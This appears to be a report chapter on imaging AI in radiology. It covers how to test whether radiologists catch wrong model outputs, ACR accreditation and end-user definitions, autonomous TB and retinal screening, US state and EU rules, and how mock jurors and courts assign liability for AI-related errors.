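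Twenty wrong outputs are enough to tell these two readers apart, because the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 58% to 92% for Reader A and from 11% to 47% for Reader B. But twenty is too few to set a fair pass mark. If the hospital required 14 out of 20, a radiologist who really catches 80% of errors would fail about one time in twelve, and one who catches only 60% would pass one time in four. It is better to respond to a low score by retesting the reader and looking at the cases together than by withdrawing access.

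Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the British fellowship examination could in future show candidates AI interpretations, some of them wrong. These could appear in the short-case paper, in which candidates write reports on 25 X-rays. They could also appear in the oral examination, where candidates would have to show that they know the software's pitfalls and are willing to override it.

This would be a real advance on multiple-choice questions about AI, but 25 interpretations is a small sample. If five were wrong and candidates had to catch four, someone who catches 80% of errors would fail about one time in four, and someone who catches half would pass about one time in five. The examiners would do better to count these cases towards the overall mark than to require a separate pass on them. A national examination also can't test a trainee on the model their hospital uses.

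A hospital can run its own test for that, using errors found in its acceptance testing. The Danish hospital's study would have supplied more than enough false alarms but only eight missed haemorrhages, so hospitals with the same software version may need to pool their missed cases. The test should use the model's own outputs where possible, because invented errors may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

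If 20 of the 100 scans in a test have wrong outputs, readers may become more careful than usual. Including 20 errors at a more realistic rate of 5% would take 400 scans, or nearly seven hours of work at a minute each. Spreading the scans over several months would make the workload manageable and would also test radiologists in a more ordinary frame of mind.

### Using the override log

Routine logs can be used for part of a competence test if somebody checks the diagnoses. A reviewer who checked only the 24 scans on which each radiologist overrode the model's output, instead of all 100, would find that two thirds of Reader A's overrides were justified and about a fifth of Reader B's.

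The shortcut fails for a radiologist who rarely overrides the model. Someone who rejected five outputs, all of them wrong, would have a perfect record on this check despite having accepted the other 15 errors. The reviewer therefore also needs a sample of accepted outputs. About 16% of this radiologist's accepted outputs would be wrong, compared with 5% of Reader A's. The sample has to be larger in everyday work because the model makes fewer errors there.

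Comparing override rates across users and over time can often show whether a user needs more training or the model is performing badly, which a raw rate alone can't show. If one radiologist overrides the model far more than colleagues who read the same kind of scans, someone should review that radiologist's cases. If everyone's rate rises in the week after an update, the model is more likely to be the cause.

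### ARCH-AI and the new accreditation programme

The College already recognises facilities that use AI responsibly, through ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI), a programme it launched in June 2024. The ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* lists what a facility must confirm about itself. The facility needs a governance group, an inventory of its models and a process for local experts to test them. It must also monitor performance and register for Assess-AI.

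To meet the criteria on users, a facility must document its training procedures and give local users the instructions for use of each model. The ACR also recommends training beyond these instructions. None of the criteria requires testing users, so a facility could meet them all even if every user in the department were like Reader B.

Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities have joined. AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report from a June 2026 conference, puts enrolment in Assess-AI at 171 facilities. The two counts may use different definitions or dates. ARCH-AI's criteria include registering to take part, so some recognised facilities may have signed up for the registry without yet sending it data.

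Accreditation should be more demanding because outsiders do the checking. *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*, a March 2025 article in Radiology Business, describes accreditation as a peer-reviewed process that examines areas such as staff qualifications, equipment and policies. The College could not start until it had a practice parameter to base the programme on, and it intends to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation is established.

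The College announced the accreditation programme on 1 December 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), ten pilot sites will begin in early 2027. The programme will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, and cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device. In June, AuntMinnie reported that the College expected its Council's approval in spring 2027, so the pilots may well begin before the final rules exist.

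Like ARCH-AI, the programme accredits facilities. It will assess staff training, among other things, but the announcement doesn't mention examining individual clinicians. A reviewer could therefore find complete training logs without learning which clinicians catch the model's errors.

Accrediting a facility can still involve checking the individuals who work there. When the College accredits a CT facility, it requires each physician who reads there to meet standards for training and case numbers. It could also ask the AI pilot sites for each user's results on a set of scans with known wrong outputs, starting with one widely used model. Ten sites would be too few to set a national pass mark, but they could find out how long such a test takes, how much colleagues' scores differ and whether radiologists are willing to take it.

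## Who may use imaging AI and who answers for errors

The American College of Radiology widened its definition of a qualified end-user between 2024 and 2026. The earlier definition, in its draft law, uses the term "licensed physician" and would let only physicians who meet the rest of the definition use an imaging AI device. The later one, in its practice parameter, uses "licensed practitioner", which on its face also covers nurse practitioners, physician assistants and, in some places, radiographers.

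### Physicians and other practitioners

The new term "end-users" covers fewer people than it seems to. The American College of Radiology's parameter describes physicians as "most often the qualified end-users", and it requires every user to meet the College's standard for the relevant type of imaging. For CT, that standard sets out routes to qualification for radiologists and for physicians from other specialties. A physician assistant could therefore fit the wording of the definition but have no obvious way to qualify.

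| Clinician | 2024 draft law | 2026 parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician | Has the right licence, but must be able to read the scan unaided | The same, with the College's qualifications for that type of scan |
| Cardiologist | Likely to qualify for the heart scans they already read | The same, but probably not for a lung nodule on those scans |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | Excluded | Admitted by the wording, but with no clear route for CT |
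| Radiographer (technologist) | Excluded | Possibly admitted if licensed, but the parameter gives technologists a separate role in checking the images that go in |

For mammograms the change makes no difference, since federal rules already require the interpreting physician to hold a medical licence.

A job title is a rough guide to who can read an image. In Britain, radiographers with postgraduate training report many X-rays themselves, while plenty of physicians have not read one since medical school. "Practitioner" is a better term than "physician" for who may use imaging AI if somebody checks each person's ability to read the images. Without that check, the broader term would only allow more people to use the AI.

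Neither document defines "use". If receiving an alert counts as using the device, the draft law would bar a hospital from sending stroke alerts to a neurologist or emergency physician who can't read a head CT. The draft also requires a qualified end-user to validate all relevant output before anyone makes a decision about care, and a stroke team that starts preparing for a procedure when the alert arrives has arguably already made one. A legislature that copied the text would have to settle both points.

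### The case for a strict rule

If the user can't read the image, nobody checks the software's output. When a family doctor accepts whatever a chest X-ray tool returns, the tool is interpreting the X-ray alone, although the manufacturer obtained clearance by showing that it helped people who could read the X-ray themselves.

The experiments on wrong advice also support a strict rule. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more often than very experienced ones. In the aneurysm study, false marks swayed the residents but not the senior neuroradiologists. Even the least experienced readers were radiologists or residents, so clinicians with less training in imaging would probably be at least as easy to mislead.

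But weaker readers also gain the most when the software is right. The same residents found more aneurysms with the software, and annotated X-rays helped internal medicine and emergency physicians more than they helped radiologists.

Whether a strict rule on who may use imaging AI protects patients depends on who would otherwise read the image. Suppose an emergency physician working at night finds 70 of 100 fractures without a model and 88 with one, and a radiologist rereads every X-ray in the morning. Keeping the model from the physician would leave 18 more patients with an unrecognised fracture until morning. If no radiologist rereads the X-rays, those fractures might stay unrecognised. The physician might also raise more false alarms with the model, which would matter more without a second reading.

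Where a qualified reader is available within the hour, the strict rule has few drawbacks and the College is right to want it. But the College's members would do the extra reading, so they have a stake in the rule as well as expertise.

### Screening for tuberculosis without a reader

Many places where tuberculosis (TB) is common have no radiologist to read chest X-rays. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for TB screening and triage in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO first made it in 2021, and a guideline from WHO (2025) keeps it.

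The software WHO calls computer-aided detection does more than CADe tools, which mark an image for a radiologist. It scores each X-ray, and people whose X-rays score above a threshold go on to further testing. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the experts who made the recommendation considered three independent evaluations of three products. They thought it essential that developers have no access to the X-rays used in such evaluations.

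In June 2025 WHO approved six newer products after an independent assessment on a separate validation platform, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice on the website of EATG, a European HIV patients' group. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and people who screen positive should have a confirmatory test before they start treatment.

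*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Manila where nobody read each X-ray. Staff used CAD4TB software to decide who should give a sputum sample for a molecular TB test. They started with a threshold of 25 because it sent about 35% of people for testing, the same share as the radiologists who had worked there before, though not necessarily the same people.

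The staff then adjusted the threshold as results came in. They had raised it to 28 within weeks, and eight months later the software was referring 32.6% of people and the project was finding TB in 4.9% of everyone screened. After they raised it again, to 32, referrals fell below 25% and the share found to have TB fell to 4.2%. Per 1,000 people screened, that is at least 76 fewer sputum tests and about seven fewer cases found. The project was screening different people by then, so the higher threshold may not explain the whole difference. Over the year, the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

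No single person in Manila had to meet the College's definition. Sputum tests identified the software's false alarms, and staff who monitored the referral rate noticed that the threshold was badly set. But nobody tested the people whose X-rays scored below the threshold, so the project could neither find nor count the TB cases that the software missed.

Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* reports interviews with staff from the same project. They said the software increased screening capacity, but they had to learn new skills, found their new roles difficult at first, and wanted training and technical support. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), the value of these programmes depends on the threshold, the workflow and the capacity for confirmatory testing, as well as on accuracy.

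### Retinal screening and the objections to autonomous reading

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which primary care clinics in the United States can use to check retinal photographs of adults with diabetes without a specialist reader. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months. In the trial behind the authorisation, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

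If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, those figures would mean 13 missed cases and 90 unnecessary referrals. An eye specialist would sort out the unnecessary referrals. The missed cases could be detected a year later, which may be tolerable for a disease that usually progresses slowly. A missed brain haemorrhage can kill within hours, so the same error rate would be unacceptable for software that read head scans on its own. A head scan can also show dozens of other conditions, whereas the retinal software checks for only one.

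The ACR and the RSNA objected to autonomous software in a letter to the FDA after a workshop in February 2020. They opposed autonomous uses including identifying normal examinations and ruling out critical diseases without a physician, according to Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. They argued that models often perform poorly on varied groups of patients, that scanners and protocols differ too much between sites, and that no mechanism ensured that performance lasted. They also wanted any software that replaced a physician to use the patient's context and notice secondary findings.

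The letter is old, but evidence from ordinary hospitals still supports its first two objections. RAPID ICH raised far more false alarms in Denmark than expected from its clearance figures, and a scanner upgrade in Scotland disrupted a breast model's scores. The College's Assess-AI registry now partly monitors whether performance lasts, but it compares the model with the radiologist's report, so it can't check scans that no radiologist reads. A hospital that let software clear normal X-rays on its own would still need radiologists to read a random sample of them.

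The two societies did accept some autonomous uses. Ridley reports that they favoured software that looks for chronic conditions such as emphysema, fatty liver and osteoporosis on scans ordered for another reason, then sends the result straight to the patient's care team. This is in tension with the 2026 parameter, which recommends against communicating an output until a qualified end-user has incorporated it into a report. The earlier position makes sense for these conditions because they are often missing from the patient's problem list, although false alarms would still send some healthy people for tests.

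### What US states require

Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026), a law firm's summary of state rules as of 4 May 2026, lists no healthcare provider law that limits imaging AI to people who can read the image unaided. The closest is Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. It lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids it, and they review all AI-generated records to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI.

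The Texas rule covers practitioners generally, so a nurse practitioner whose licence allows the diagnosis could satisfy it. As the law firm summarises it, the rule does not require practitioners to interpret the image independently or to be trained on the product. The summary does not make clear whether an AI-generated "record" includes a mark on a scan or only a draft report.

Several other enacted rules affect who may use AI:

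| State | Rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, Kentucky, Rhode Island | Eye care statutes (2018 to 2023) | Let eye professionals use automated assessments for glasses or contact lenses, but not as the sole basis for a prescription |
| New Mexico | Nursing board regulations (January 2026) | Let nurses, including advanced practice nurses, use AI to support their judgement, and keep them fully accountable |
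| Utah | Senate Bill 150 (effective May 2026) | Sets up a review of whether AI should widen what a licensed profession may do |
| Delaware | House Bill 191 (April 2026) | Forbids licensing an AI system as a physician, physician assistant or nurse |

Utah's law could eventually matter most to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Before recommending that a profession be allowed to do more with AI, the state's reviewers must consider evidence of safety and effectiveness, the training available and the risk to patients. This is a more open way to decide who may use AI than choosing between "physician" and "practitioner" in a definition.

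Medical boards have also issued non-statutory guidance for their licensees. According to Holland & Knight, North Carolina's board expects licensees who use AI to be able to justify either following or departing from the AI's recommendation. For a radiologist, this includes accepting or overriding a flag.

Many of the state laws that require human review apply to insurers instead. They bar an insurer from denying payment for a scan based on software alone, but don't regulate who interprets the scan. One example is Alabama's Senate Bill 63, which became law three weeks after the American College of Radiology's statement of 26 March 2026. AuntMinnie's report on that statement, *ACR tracks wave of state radiology AI legislation*, still describes it as a bill.

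Two other proposals in that account would directly affect clinical care. California's Assembly Bill 2575 would require disclosure of AI use in care and tighten accountability when a decision informed by AI harms a patient. Iowa's House Study Bill 766 would set up licensing and oversight for "autonomous service providers", which is nearly the opposite of Delaware's approach. Both were still proposals in late March 2026.

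### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to risk. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, which in practice covers most imaging AI. Three of the Act's articles affect the people who use these devices. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 changed both the rules and when they apply.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It originally required companies and hospitals to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" its development but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to the official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the stricter duty did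 not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones. A hospital can now probably comply by offering its radiologists a suitable course, even if some of them learn little from it.

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting the output correctly and being able to disregard it. This resembles the College's "ability to assess the validity of its output", but Article 14 requires the manufacturer to build a product that makes the assessment possible.

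Under Article 26, a hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign oversight to competent people (summarised in Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*). Article 26 does not restrict oversight to physicians or require an overseer to read images unaided. A hospital could adopt the College's definition as its test of competence or choose a weaker one.

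Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to imaging AI. The amendment moved the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules will not cover a system already on the market by then unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged 2027 model indefinitely without the Article 26 duty, but a public hospital that counts as a public authority could do so only until 2 August 2030.

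The European Commission may also weaken Article 14 for medical devices. By August 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit certain articles of the AI Act in those cases. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, those articles include 14 but not 26. Hospitals would therefore still have to find competent overseers even if the Commission relaxed the manufacturer's duty to design systems they can oversee.

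### Dividing the blame

To win a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury, so a wrong output alone is not enough. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, an article on Romanian practice, gives similar conditions for a radiologist's liability: harm, a causal link and fault.

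Clinicians have a duty to act as a reasonably competent practitioner would with the information and resources available at the time. Santangelo and colleagues point out that this standard can change. Using a poorly validated tool could be negligent today, but failing to use a good tool without good reason could also be negligent once it appears in guidelines.

They suggest that the main responsibility depends on what went wrong:

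- The clinician may be mainly responsible for following an obviously implausible output without checking it.
- The hospital may be if it installed the model without adequate validation, training, staffing or monitoring.
- The manufacturer may be if the model behaved outside its documented specifications or failed despite proper use.

More than one of these often applies. A contract between the hospital and the manufacturer can divide tasks such as updates and access to logs, but it can't remove duties that the law imposes.

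*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

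European patients will soon have a stronger claim against the manufacturer. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Each country's own law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was at fault, and the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025.

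### How mock jurors judge a radiologist

American juries decide many disputed malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how an AI output affects jurors' decisions. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether AI was involved, whether it had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

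Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

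The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. The share of participants who blamed the radiologist was nearly 19 points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when no AI was used. The share was 50% when the AI also missed the bleed and 56% with no AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There is therefore little evidence that a model's miss protects the radiologist unless jurors also learn how often the model misses. Telling participants about error rates reduced perceived liability, which the researchers attribute to people otherwise assuming that AI is always right.

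An AI flag may also make a missed finding look more obvious than it was. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, said that jurors find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. An AI flag has already pointed it out, and the hospital may have stored the mark with the scan.

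Jurors also see only the disagreements that ended badly. If a radiologist in Stockholm had overridden every Aidoc flag on scans they had called negative, they might have been right more often than wrong, but only the 17 flags that marked real haemorrhages could have led to a lawsuit. A jury that knows the share of false flags can at least judge whether an override was reasonable.

The order of reading also seems to matter. In a follow-up experiment published in March 2026, 282 participants considered a radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if they read it both before and after. If the groups were equal in size, the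 95% confidence interval for that difference would be about 11 to 33 percentage points.

This gives radiologists a legal reason, as well as a clinical one, to read first and record their answer. But more than half of the participants blamed the radiologist who read twice. According to AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, the study can't predict real verdicts and leaves open whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

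Experiments on treatment decisions also find a legal risk in disagreeing with AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts largely decide whether a doctor met the standard of care.

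The invented patient came to harm after receiving either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. The Americans rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had advised that dose | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated the doctor's decision about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the doctor gave. Even a doctor who gave ordinary treatment was rated less reasonable if the AI had advised something else. The 248 German physicians also rated an unusual dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, so medical training does not seem to remove the effect. But a radiologist who misses a bleed is in a different position from an oncologist who chooses a dose, and all the participants answered a short survey without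 hearing lawyers or expert witnesses.

If real juries behave similarly, the law may encourage automation bias among radiologists. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the studies on missed bleeds, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI and that patients then face follow-up tests and anxiety. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study had described this pressure. Telling users to assess every output critically will work less well if they expect a jury to punish them for rejecting one.

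### Responsibility for faults the user cannot see

According to the American College of Radiology's parameter, the practice and its users "ultimately bear responsibility and liability for the care rendered". The practice must ensure that users are licensed, credentialed and working within their scope of practice. The passage does not mention the manufacturer.

There is a reasonable argument for holding both the practice and the radiologist responsible for errors made with imaging AI. The practice chose the product, decided who could use it and had the chance to test it, and the radiologist signed the report. If either could avoid responsibility by blaming the software, patients might struggle to hold anyone accountable for their care, and radiologists would have less reason to search the scan themselves.

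The objection to relying on clinicians to catch errors is that many faults are invisible from the workstation. Radiologists in the Scottish screening service could not have seen from one mammogram that an upgrade had shifted the model's scores. A doctor who passes on a miscalibrated cancer risk score has no way to detect the error. Santangelo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to make clinicians the only safeguard against errors in software that handles many cases, changes without notice or presents its results in ways that encourage users to accept them. In their view, users have meaningful control only if they have enough competence, time, information and authority, as well as an effective alternative.

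A fairer division would follow who could have found the fault:

| Fault | Who could have found it | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reader misses a visible haemorrhage that the model also missed | The radiologist, by searching the scan | The radiologist |
| Staff treat an unflagged stroke scan as negative | The clinician, and the hospital that trained them | Both |
| A scanner upgrade shifts the model's scores | The hospital, by watching flag rates | The hospital, and the manufacturer if it knew of the problem |
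| A new version is less accurate than its documentation | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| A risk score is badly calibrated | The manufacturer, through long follow-up | The manufacturer |

Not every miss covered by the first row is negligent. A hospital that expects a radiologist to check ten draft sentences in 25 seconds has helped cause the miss, and a court should be able to take that into account.

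A court could still divide liability in this way, because a professional society such as the College can't decide who is liable. But the College's statement might influence what radiologists expect and what hospitals demand from suppliers. A practice that assumes it will carry all the liability has less reason to negotiate for access to the manufacturer's logs, notice of changes or compensation for defects.

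After an injury, the parties may need records of the software version, the images it received, its score, what appeared on the screen and what the user did next to prove which fault occurred. Without these records, the patient may be unable to prove a defect, and the radiologist may be unable to show that the software never displayed the warning they supposedly ignored.
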